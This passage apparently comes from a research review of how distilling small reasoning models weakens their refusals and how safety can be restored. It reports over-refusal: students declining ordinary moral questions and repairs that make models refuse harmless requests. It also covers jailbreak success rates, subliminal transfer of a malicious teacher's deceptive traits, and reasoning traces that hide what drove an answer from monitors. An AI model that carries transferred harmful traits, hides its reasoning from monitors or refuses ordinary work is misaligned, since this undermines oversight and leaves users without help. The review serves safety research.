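Some students started from finished chat assistants, and several of them refused far fewer harmful requests than those assistants did. Zhao and colleagues tested four such students on StrongReject, a set of undisguised harmful requests, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 95.2% of the requests, while OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning student built on it, refused 37.3%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused 95.0%, while two students built on it, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, refused 46.0% and 49.4%.

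This is the clearest evidence that distillation can remove safety behaviour, because each student had that behaviour before distillation and its size did not change. Some responses that were not refusals may have been safe, but these are unlikely to explain a fall of 45 points or more.

The fourth student was R1's 70B model, which fell only from 95.6% to 89.2%. It differs from the others in size, model family and training data, so the result does not show which of these differences limited the drop.

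The pattern was different on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where all the models rarely refused, including the Instruct models. The two 32B students refused less often than their starting model, at 5.8% and 4.9% compared with 13.3%. OpenThinker-7B's refusal rate rose from 10.7% to 12.5%, and the 70B student's rose from 19.5% to 28.3%.

The 70B student's other results are just as mixed. Zhou and colleagues found it less safe than Llama 3.3 on five of their six tests, with the largest fall, 27 points, on misuse of a code interpreter. On the sixth, the student resisted 25.4% of jailbreaks and Llama 3.3 resisted 17.9%, which contradicts their description of the loss as consistent across all their safety tests. The improvement on WildJailbreak, in a separate study with different prompts, makes a fluke less likely. In Chinese, the student also refused slightly more often than Llama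 3.3 and gave half as many harmful answers.

A result from Li and colleagues at Huawei looks much worse. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with misleading text added to each request, unsafe responses rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% after it. Their scoring may account for part of the increase. They counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer contained harmful content, so a student that wrote harmful content in its trace and then refused would still fail. The original Llama model writes no separate trace, so it could fail only on its answer. Li and colleagues also name Llama 3.1 as the starting model, whereas DeepSeek-AI used Llama 3.3.

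Distillation seems to have made the 70B student more willing to carry out plainly harmful tasks in English, but slightly more resistant to some disguised ones. The loss in safety ranges from a few points to about 50, depending on the requests, the attack and whether the reasoning trace is scored.

### Toxicity, stereotypes and privacy

Safety covers more than harmful requests. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) also tested models for toxic language, stereotypes, leaks of personal data, moral judgement and willingness to admit ignorance. They compared four distilled R1 students, with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to Instruct models of the same size, none of which was a student's starting model.

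The largest gap was on harmful requests. The safety score, the share of adversarial prompts that did not draw a harmful response, was 80% for the Instruct models and 20% for the students. The paper's results for individual models cover its other measures but not this one, so readers can't check whether one or two weak students account for the difference.

The students scored almost the same on toxicity as the Instruct models they were paired with. The researchers gave each model about 1,200 toxic openings to continue and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. With neutral instructions, the students averaged 20.28% and the four Instruct models with distilled partners averaged 20.01%, a gap of about 0.3 points. The average for all the Instruct models was 17.72%, which widens the gap to about 2.6 points, but it includes Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scored only 8.55%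 and has no distilled partner in the study.

The near-tie hides large differences in both directions between individual students and their Instruct counterparts. The 7B student scored 15.7% and its counterpart 32.6%, while the 8B student scored 19.7% and its counterpart 8.1%. When the models were instructed to use toxic language, the 8B student's score rose to 50.1%, while its counterpart's stayed at 8.1%.

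The headline average for stereotyped responses was 10.50% for the students and 4.91% for the Instruct models. Almost all of the students' average comes from the 1.5B model, which gave stereotyped responses 39% of the time, while the other three averaged 1%. When the instructions tried to provoke hostility towards a particular group, the students did better than their Instruct counterparts, averaging 25% compared with 38%. This was mainly because the 8B student's rate was 22%, compared with 79% for its Instruct counterpart.

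Privacy was the students' best result. Each prompt contained personal details about five people, such as email addresses, and then asked for one of those details. With no examples in the prompt, the students still disclosed the information 81.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the Instruct models. With three examples of refusing, the rates fell to 5.1% and 22.4%. With three examples of disclosing, they were 49.7% and 96.5%. The R1 students disclosed less than the models from either of the other training routes in the study.

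The students' caution was also misplaced. They declined to give a verdict on 32.0% of ordinary moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the Instruct models. When asked about events after their training had ended, which they could not have known about, they declined only 8.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the Instruct models.

Kini and colleagues conclude that distillation preserves behaviour better than supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, but this depends on how they label the models. The R1 students, which they count as distilled, were also trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Their fine-tuning group consists of s1.1 models, which Zhao and colleagues classify as distilled. The s1.1 models were much more toxic, averaging 41.93% compared with 20.28% for the distilled group. Counting them as distilled would raise that group's average to about 29.6%. The evidence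 supports only the narrower claim that R1's students kept certain good behaviours better than the s1.1 models did.

### Newer students and the missing test

Most of these measurements are of students that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Few tests seem to compare newer small reasoning models with their own teachers, and the closest ones each leave out part of the comparison.

Li and colleagues compared a later R1 student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with the finished Qwen3-8B, which they treat as its starting model. When harmful requests included added misleading text, 9.0% of the student's responses were unsafe, compared with 16.1% of Qwen3-8B's. Under a stronger attack, the rates were nearly equal, at 37.3% and 36.5%. The study did not test the student's teacher.

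In the same study, Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning was consistently less safe than Ministral-3-14B-Instruct. Mistral trained both models from the same base, so this compares two kinds of later training rather than a student with its teacher. Learning to reason doesn't necessarily make a small model unsafe, since the safest of the 32 open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also writes reasoning traces.

A safer teacher does not guarantee a safer student. In the multilingual jailbreak study by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded against the teacher, o1-mini, 3.1% of the time. The attack success rate for Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT rose from 5.0% to 21.6% after training on o1-mini's refusals. Further runs with different random seeds averaged 19.7%, so the increase was not limited to one training run. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, an April 2026 paper, reports that when small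 models learned safe behaviour from several reasoning models, the students' safety varied with the teacher, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or capability.

A student can be less safe than both its teacher and the model it was built on. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a student built on LLaMA-3 8B and trained on the answers of Meditron-7B, a medical model. LLaMA Guard judged the student's answers unsafe on 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the starting model. The test was small, and none of these models is an R1-style reasoning model.

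Matching the teacher can also be the wrong goal. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (November 2026), a study of on-policy distillation, tracks how often Qwen3 and Gemma-3 students refuse harmful and harmless requests. With one prompt template, the Gemma-3 student refused 10% of harmless requests, while its teacher refused 32%. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would have become less useful, so the researchers switched to another template for the Gemma models.

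The main studies chose different models for comparison, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | Students | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | R1's 70B student | Teacher and safety-tuned starting model |
| Zhang and colleagues (China Unicom) | All six R1 students | Instruct models, of which only the 70B was a starting model; R1's scores follow from the averages |
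| Zhao and colleagues | OpenThinker-7B and 32B, s1.1-32B, R1's 70B student | Safety-tuned starting models |
| Li and colleagues | Several R1 students, including a newer 8B model | Starting models as the paper identifies them, some tuned and some not |
| Kini and colleagues | Four R1 students, 1.5B to 14B | Instruct models that were not the starting models |
| Zhang and colleagues (multilingual jailbreaks) | Three small chat models | Teacher and starting models |
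| *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* | One 8B medical model | Teacher and starting model |

We lack a test that compares a current 4B to 14B reasoning student with the teacher that wrote its traces, its actual starting model and a safety-tuned model of the same size. The test should give all four models the same harmful and harmless prompts, use the same judge and apply no outside filter.

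## Why safety behaviour changes and whether it can be restored

Most models distilled from R1 refuse weakly because they started from models without safety training. OpenThinker-7B's refusal rate fell from 95% before distillation to 37% after it, which needs another explanation.

The right repair depends on why safety behaviour changed. If the format of the training text weakened it, a publisher can change the format. But a publisher could read every training example and still miss the problem if a teacher model's weaknesses can pass through harmless text.

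### Harmless data and the chat template

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training text contains nothing harmful. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues measured this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), using three safety-tuned chat models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. Each learned from a larger model in its own family on a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.

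The researchers trained two copies of each student on the same text, one with the chat template and one without it. The chat template is the set of special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. They then tested every copy with the markers, as a normal chat application would use it. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, where lower rates are safer.

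| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

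All three students became less safe on both tests after training with the template. Without the template, the declines in safety were mostly small, although Llama's HarmBench rate still more than doubled.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template drives the damage, but their follow-up suggests that the match between the student's and teacher's templates matters more. The Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% when only the student used the template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Llama showed the same pattern on HarmBench, with rates of 13.4% for the student only, 11.4% for the teacher only, and 39.8% for both. The mismatched students may simply have learned less overall. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a score for how well they followed ordinary instructions.

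Much of the safety loss comes from fine-tuning in general, since it can occur without a teacher. When Gemma trained with the template on the written answers alone, its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 53.2%, slightly worse than with a teacher. Qwen's HarmBench rate rose to 31.9% without a teacher, about the same as with one. Only Llama did much worse with a teacher, at 39.8% compared with 22.5% without.

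The researchers also measured each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They compared this direction before and after distillation, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. Gemma scored 0.99 after training without the template and 0.53 after training with it. The template-trained model also separated harmful from harmless prompts less than half as widely along its own refusal direction. These shifts accompany the loss of refusals, but this doesn't prove that they cause it.

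Dropping the template during training helps protect safety behaviour, but Gemma then improved less at following instructions. Its instruction-following score, based on word overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template but only to 23.6 without it. The protection also depends on how people run the model. When tested without the template's markers, the Gemma student trained without them complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the original model.

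Budathoki and colleagues used only general instructions and left mathematics, code and reasoning data for later work. They also trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Their result makes the fall in OpenThinker-7B's refusals less surprising, but it doesn't show that the template caused it.

### Refusals that depend on the opening sentence

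An ordinary chat model's refusal usually shows in its first few words. A reasoning model writes a trace first, so whether it refuses could be settled at any point in that trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) looked for that point in four open models. Three were distilled (R1's 7B and 8B students and Qwen3-8B), and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

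The experiment began with 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, with five reasoning traces generated for each prompt and five answers for each trace. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0, a refusal, to 1, full and specific compliance. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer scores 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each trace, so the choice of trace accounts for all of the variation. In all four models, fixing the trace substantially reduced the spread, so the trace affects whether the model refuses.

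Yamaguchi and colleagues then examined 32 prompts per model on which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. The 8B student's outcome usually settled within the first few sentences, often after the first, while GPT-OSS-20B's settled gradually along the trace.

Small differences in wording changed the result. For one request about identity theft, the researchers gave the 8B student five opening sentences with similar meanings and generated 15 completions from each. The average compliance score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98, depending on the opening. The same five sentences had broadly similar effects on the 7B student, which DeepSeek built on a different model family. Both students may have learned from R1 to associate certain openings with refusal, but the researchers did not run the test on R1.

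One explanation is that distillation teaches a student model to write text that looks like deliberation better than it teaches the model to deliberate. The student learns to continue R1's text, so a response that opens like a worked solution may go on to give one, whatever the subject. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, had safety training that taught it to reason about written policies and rewarded it for the result.

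That difference in training is also the main weakness of the comparison, because GPT-OSS-20B's safety training alone might explain the gradual pattern. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the 8B student. The outcome varied on all 32 prompts, so the results don't cover requests that a student always refuses or always answers. Repeating the sentence-by-sentence test on a repaired R1 student would show whether safety examples can produce the gradual pattern without reinforcement learning.

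If a model's refusal depends on an opening sentence that the software picks partly at random, a model that refuses a prompt once may comply on the next run. Testers therefore need several responses to each borderline prompt, and should report how often the responses differ.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. In one, they instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained only on these numbers sometimes came to favour cats.

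The same thing can happen with weak refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two 7B chat models to five different degrees. Each weakened model then answered about 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers from the unweakened teacher. The researchers measured how much of the damage reached the student with a transfer ratio:

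$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's attack success rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate} - \text{original teacher's rate}}$$

A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means the student lost as much safety as the teacher. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher's attack success rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so the ratio was 54 ÷ 88, or about 0.61.

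Llama 2 was more resistant. When its teacher's rate was 45%, the student's was 5%, close to the control's 2%. When the teacher's rate reached 94%, the student's rose to 25%. With only 100 test prompts, the smaller ratios are unreliable. Because the training data was ordinary prose, part of the effect may also have come from a visible change of style, such as fewer warnings.

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a malicious system prompt and trained students only on number sequences it generated. On 300 open questions, judge models rated 10.7% of a student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. Human judges found slightly higher rates, reaching 38.0% after 40,000 examples. Because the training data contained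 only numbers, these results are harder to attribute to a change of style.

A test based on refusals would have missed this change. The students were about as likely as before to open with a refusal phrase when given harmful instructions, even though their answers to open questions had become deceptive and authoritarian. A small pilot could also miss it, because in tests with harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, the teacher's trait became clearer as the number of distinct examples grew, even when total training stayed fixed.

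Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning works. The usual explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters, so that training on almost any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's and the student acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) defends this requirement, arguing that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it turns a trait into numbers, so only a student with very similar internal structure can reverse the process.

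*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) contradicts that. In experiments on base models, transfer occurred without shared starting parameters, training text, size or architecture. It also occurred without LoRA, contrary to the title of the June paper. Dong and colleagues also found transfer between model families, though it was weaker and noisier for preferences. In one case they told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, and a Gemma student trained on 100,000 unrelated examples came to rank GPT as its own most likely identity.

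The dispute matters for R1's students because they belong to the Qwen and Llama families and so don't share R1's starting parameters. If subliminal learning requires shared starting parameters, it can't explain their behaviour. Otherwise, the students could have picked up weak refusals from the early version of R1 that wrote their traces, even from traces that only solved mathematics problems. This remains a conjecture, because neither König and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues used reasoning traces. DeepSeek could test it by training two students on the same problems, one with traces from the early version and the other with traces from the finished R1.

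### Why safe answers from R1 were not enough

*RealSafe-R1* suggests that a student's safety can be repaired with a small amount of further training. It reports that students trained on its 15,000 traces, which R1 wrote under explicit instructions about refusing, resist harmful requests and jailbreaks better and keep their reasoning ability. The paper attributes the preserved reasoning to training text that stays close to what the models would normally write.

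The instructions matter a great deal. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, presented at the ACL conference in July, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) from Tsinghua University and Huawei first tried to restore safety without them. They collected R1's responses to harmful requests, kept 1,000 that a safety filter accepted, and added 100 harmless prompts to limit over-refusal. They then fine-tuned R1's 7B, 8B and 32B students and Qwen3-14B on this data.

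The repair made the 7B student more likely to refuse plain requests but gave little protection against someone trying to get past the refusal. When the test's 50 questions were asked without an attack, harmful responses fell from 60% to 20%. On the same questions, the success rate of an attack called PAIR fell only from 66% to 54%. That is a drop from 33 successes to 27, which is small enough to be chance.

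To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to search the training traces for five risky patterns:

- The trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- The trace recognises the harm but wavers over whether to meet the harmful request itself.
- The trace rejects the harmful request but wavers over its harmless-looking framing, such as a role the user wants the model to play. The researchers call this weak vacillation.
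- The trace adds harmful details while explaining the danger.
- The answer contradicts the trace, for example by complying after the trace has concluded that it should refuse.

The filter removed many examples of the other patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. These traces contain nothing harmful, so a filter for harmful content doesn't reject them. In a smaller experiment with 250 examples per run, removing every pattern except weak vacillation didn't improve safety, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

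Filtering out all five patterns after generation would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers changed the instructions they gave R1. They told it to assess the risk first, refuse immediately if the request broke the rules, ignore any reframing and keep the answer consistent with the trace. They also tried short traces from GPT-4o and a fixed refusal with an empty trace. The table gives the results for the 7B student, including a version that used RealSafe-R1's instructions on 1,000 examples rather than its full dataset.

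| Safety data for the 7B student | Harmful responses, no attack | PAIR attack success | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 66% | 0.8% | 58.4% |
| R1's safe responses | 20% | 54% | 2.7% | 58.8% |
| R1 with RealSafe-R1's instructions | 4% | 32% | 5.3% | 58.6% |
| R1 with the improved instructions | 4% | 12% | 6.7% | 58.9% |
| Short traces from GPT-4o | 4% | 16% | 12.0% | 59.7% |
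| Fixed refusals with no trace | 62% | 64% | 10.0% | 58.4% |

Averaged over the four models, PAIR succeeded 76% of the time before any repair, 63% after training on R1's ordinary safe responses and 13% with the improved instructions. A thousand well-chosen examples can therefore greatly reduce PAIR's success rate. Trace length doesn't seem to matter much, because GPT-4o's short traces worked nearly as well as R1's long ones on the 7B student.

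Training on fixed refusals made the 7B student decline more harmless requests without making it safer. The refusals came with empty reasoning traces, so they gave the student no guidance for the traces it later wrote. This fits the finding that whether an R1 student refuses depends on how its trace begins. Training on the same data lowered the 32B student's score on a set of mathematics problems from 92.2% to 52.2%.

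The better repairs also had drawbacks. With the improved instructions, the 8B student's reasoning average fell from 47.2% to 41.9%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 80.0% to 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning as largely unaffected, which is true of the 7B and 32B students. Over-refusal rose in all four models. Without the 100 harmless examples, the 7B student refused as many as 54.7% of harmless requests. Those examples came from the same collection as the over-refusal test, so the reported rates may be lower than users would see on unfamiliar questions.

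### Students that write their own safety data

Another approach does not use a teacher. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, start from the idea that a student may still recognise harmful requests even when it usually complies with them. They add an instruction telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect its reasoning traces and answers. A safety filter removes unsafe responses. The student then trains on the remaining responses, with the instruction removed from the prompts, and on its normal responses to harmless prompts.

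The argument for this method is that it changes the student as little as possible. For a given prompt, let p be the student's original distribution over responses, and α the probability that one of its responses passes the filter. Let p⁺ be the distribution of the student's passing responses, and r the distribution of the responses used for training, all of which must pass. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

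The left side measures how far the training responses are from what the student would normally write. If one response in five passes the filter, the first term on the right is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, regardless of who writes the training data. The second term is zero when the data consists of the student's own passing responses, and positive when it consists of a teacher's responses that are distributed differently from those.

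This is exactly true only for harmless prompts, because the extra instruction changes how the student responds to harmful ones. The instruction is still worth having because without it, the filter kept mostly prompts that the student already handled safely, and Qwen3-8B didn't improve. Staying close to the original student doesn't guarantee good reasoning, so the method needed testing.

Lee and colleagues compared it with STAR-1, the set of 1,000 examples from a larger teacher model. The HarmBench and StrongReject figures in the table are the share of responses that Llama Guard, a judge model, rated harmful.

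| R1 student | Safety training | HarmBench | StrongReject | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 67.3% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 53.8% |
| 1.5B | ThinkSafe | 53.0% | 74.1% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| 1.5B | STAR-1 | 62.8% | 77.0% | 1.2% | 52.2% |
| 7B | None | 57.0% | 63.6% | 1.2% | 69.2% |
| 7B | ThinkSafe | 40.2% | 41.9% | 0.4% | 69.6% |
| 7B | STAR-1 | 53.0% | 47.9% | 2.4% | 68.2% |
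| 8B | None | 52.3% | 54.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| 8B | ThinkSafe | 27.1% | 26.5% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| 8B | STAR-1 | 21.3% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 64.5% |

ThinkSafe made every student safer with almost no loss of reasoning ability or increase in over-refusal. But the 1.5B student still gave harmful responses to about three quarters of StrongReject's undisguised requests after ThinkSafe, so its safety was not restored in any practical sense.

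The method did better on Qwen3-8B, where it cut the HarmBench rate from 35.1% to 9.1%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkSafe assumes the student retains some safety knowledge from earlier training, which may not be true of base models. All three students in the table started from base models. An outside teacher can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. STAR-1 reduced the 8B student's StrongReject rate to 3.5%, but the student also began refusing 12% of harmless requests, and its reasoning score fell by about 3 points. The same examples barely helped the 1.5B student.

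Both methods need little compute. ThinkSafe took about three hours for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) on two data-centre GPUs, including data generation. Reinforcement learning took about 21 hours and left the model less safe. A hobbyist with one gaming card might still find the repair a burden.

### A repair with 100 prompts

The repair method that needs the least data, *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), uses only 100 harmful prompts and no prewritten answers. It makes a temporary teacher by strengthening the model's own refusal direction until the model refuses nearly everything. The ordinary copy of the model then writes responses to the 100 prompts, and the teacher scores them token by token, as in other on-policy distillation.

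A student that copied this teacher completely would also refuse nearly everything. SafeSteer therefore limits the loss to a list S of 50 tokens whose probabilities rise most in the teacher's refusals. With p_t for the student's probabilities and q_t for the teacher's, the loss at each position is

$$L_{\text{safe}}(t) = \sum_{v \in S} p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The method limits the comparison to a short list of tokens to protect the model's general abilities. The list includes openings such as "Sorry" and words that explain a refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical". When the researchers applied the loss to the full vocabulary instead, Llama 3.2 3B's average on mathematics and coding was about 4 points lower.

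The average attack success rate across seven safety tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 5.3% to 4.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. General ability changed by less than one point in both models. The attack success rate for Llama 3 8B barely fell, from 3.8% to 3.5%.

These four models were already safe on most of the tests and none was a distilled reasoning student, so the study is better evidence that the method can improve safety than that it can restore it. Li and colleagues note that the method needs a model that can already refuse, which rules out models that have only been pretrained. Their main results also lack an over-refusal score, which matters when the teacher refuses harmless prompts too. The method is also sensitive to the choice of tokens. When the researchers built the list from the unmodified Llama 3 8B instead of the strengthened teacher, it filled up with formatting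 tokens, and training on it raised one attack success rate from 1% to 75%.

### Repairs that made models less safe

Safety data from a safe teacher can also do harm. In their multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues found that three students became less safe after training on o1-mini's refusals, and they looked for the cause. The training set contained responses to 28,190 prompts in ten languages. A judge model classed 57.2% of the responses as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" responses, which stay safe while discussing a sensitive subject, such as controversial history or an unsafe role-play.

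The researchers then repeated the training with only the simple refusals. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that drew unsafe responses. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are in brackets.

| Student | Before training | All refusals | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% (70.4%) | 13.9% (62.6%) | 5.9% (61.5%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% (60.6%) | 21.6% (53.0%) | 12.0% (55.3%) |
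| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% (92.1%) | 8.3% (87.5%) | 4.0% (87.7%) |

With simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than at the start. Gemma remained less safe than at the start, but simple refusals more than halved its loss of safety. Llama's original loss of safety was within the range of chance, so the harm was clearest in Gemma and Qwen. The mathematics losses remained in all three models, which suggests a different cause.

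Boundary responses resemble the weak vacillation in R1's traces. Both pass a check for harmful content, and both may teach a student to engage with a harmful request before declining part of it. However, simple refusals helped the students in this study, which trained without reasoning traces, while fixed refusals did nothing for R1's 7B student. Removing boundary responses could also make a model worse at answering legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, and the study's main results don't measure this effect.

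ThinkSafe reports that training on SafeChain, a set of safety traces distilled from R1, reduced the 8B R1 student's harmful responses on StrongReject from 54.0% to 46.3% but raised Qwen3-8B's from 4.5% to 39.0%. Traces that slightly improve an unsafe student can evidently make a safer one much less safe, so a publisher can't rely on a dataset's results with other models.

### Other languages, agents and later fine-tuning

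The main safety results for ThinkSafe, SafeSteer and the ACL study come from English-language benchmarks, so a repair that works in English may not protect someone who asks in another language. The multilingual study's training data contained no Swahili or Javanese. After training on all the refusals, Qwen3 8B gave fewer unusable answers in those languages but more unsafe ones, while Llama 3 8B became slightly safer in both.

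The repair studies also focus mainly on written answers to a single request. Lee and colleagues leave longer conversations and agents for future work. An agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and each step of a harmful task may look harmless on its own. A student that refuses an openly harmful question could still carry out such a task.

Repairs may be most likely to fail through later fine-tuning, because people download open models partly to adapt them. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened the safety behaviour of three safety-tuned chat models, yet the main results of the repair studies include no test after further training. A publisher could add one with little extra work by fine-tuning the repaired student on a few thousand ordinary instructions, with the chat template on, and rerunning the same harmful and harmless prompts.

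## Do the reasoning traces show what drives the answer?

The most effective repairs of models distilled from R1 changed the reasoning traces those models were trained on, which suggests that traces affect what a model finally does. These distilled models depend on their traces more than comparable models do, but the traces don't always give the real reasons for an answer, because they can leave out a hint that changed it.

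### Faithful, useful or harmful

Suppose a model explains how to pick a lock because the user claims to be a locksmith. If the trace gives that claim as the reason, it is faithful on this point, because it shows what determined the answer. It is also useful to a monitor (a person or program that checks the model for a particular fault) that is checking whether the model believes users too easily. The trace may also be harmful in itself, since it could contain the lock-picking instructions even if the model then refuses. Dangerous material appeared this way in the traces of the 70B model distilled from R1.

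A trace can have one of these properties without the others. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two on tasks that ask whether code has a security flaw. The main model was DeepSeek-14B, the same size as R1's 14B student. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that accompanied the step where it identified a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, while removing random patterns changed 5 to 11. This is borderline evidence that the step described in the trace helped produce the answer.

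A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the same model's analyses. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, but its exact accuracy was 42%, below the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across this model and two larger ones, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, the model wrote that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

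The jury failed even though it had everything it needed, so a monitor's failure doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly argues that a readable and faithful trace helps only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring can also fail on tasks that a model can't do without its trace. That study tested models of up to 31 billion parameters and covered only harmless behaviours.

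Correct reasoning is also distinct from faithful reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Shen, Tan and colleagues point out in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) that a trace can reach the right answer without reflecting how the model decided. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Lei found that unfaithfulness rose with the model's uncertainty but had only a weak or inconsistent link to whether the answer was right. The benchmark scores that publishers report for small models are therefore weak evidence of whether the models' traces are faithful.

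### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness plants a hint and checks whether the trace acknowledges it. The version that Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the hinted option.
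4. Check whether the trace in each of those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{answers the hint changed, with the hint acknowledged}}{\text{all answers the hint changed}}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and a hint changes its answer on 50 of them. The trace acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 50 cases, so the faithfulness rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. On the other 150 questions the hint has no effect, but the trace still mentions it 90 times, usually to reject it. Counting every mention would give 110 ÷ 200, or 55%, which is too high because 90 of those mentions come from questions where the hint didn't change the answer.

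Dividing the 20 acknowledgements by all 200 questions would mislead in another way. Suppose a second model follows the hint on only 10 questions and acknowledges it in 4. The two models would score 10% and 2%, although both acknowledged the hint in 40% of the cases where it changed their answer. The number of changed answers is still worth publishing next to the rate, because the second model's rate comes from only ten cases and is far less certain. The second model also gave only 6 answers with an unacknowledged influence, while the first gave 30.

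The test can make a model look less faithful than it is. A model may switch to the hinted option by chance, so testers should also measure how often its answers change between repeated runs without a hint. A hint might also lead a model to a genuine argument that then determines the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

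### Cutting or altering the trace

Testers can also check whether the answer depends on the trace at all by removing part of the trace, or stopping it early, and seeing whether the model gives a different answer.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer necessity, N. They also showed the model each sentence alone, and call the share that still produce the original answer sufficiency, S. Their overall score is

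$$\text{score} = N \times (1 - S)$$

If a trace has six sentences, removing two of them changes the answer, and one sentence is enough by itself, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

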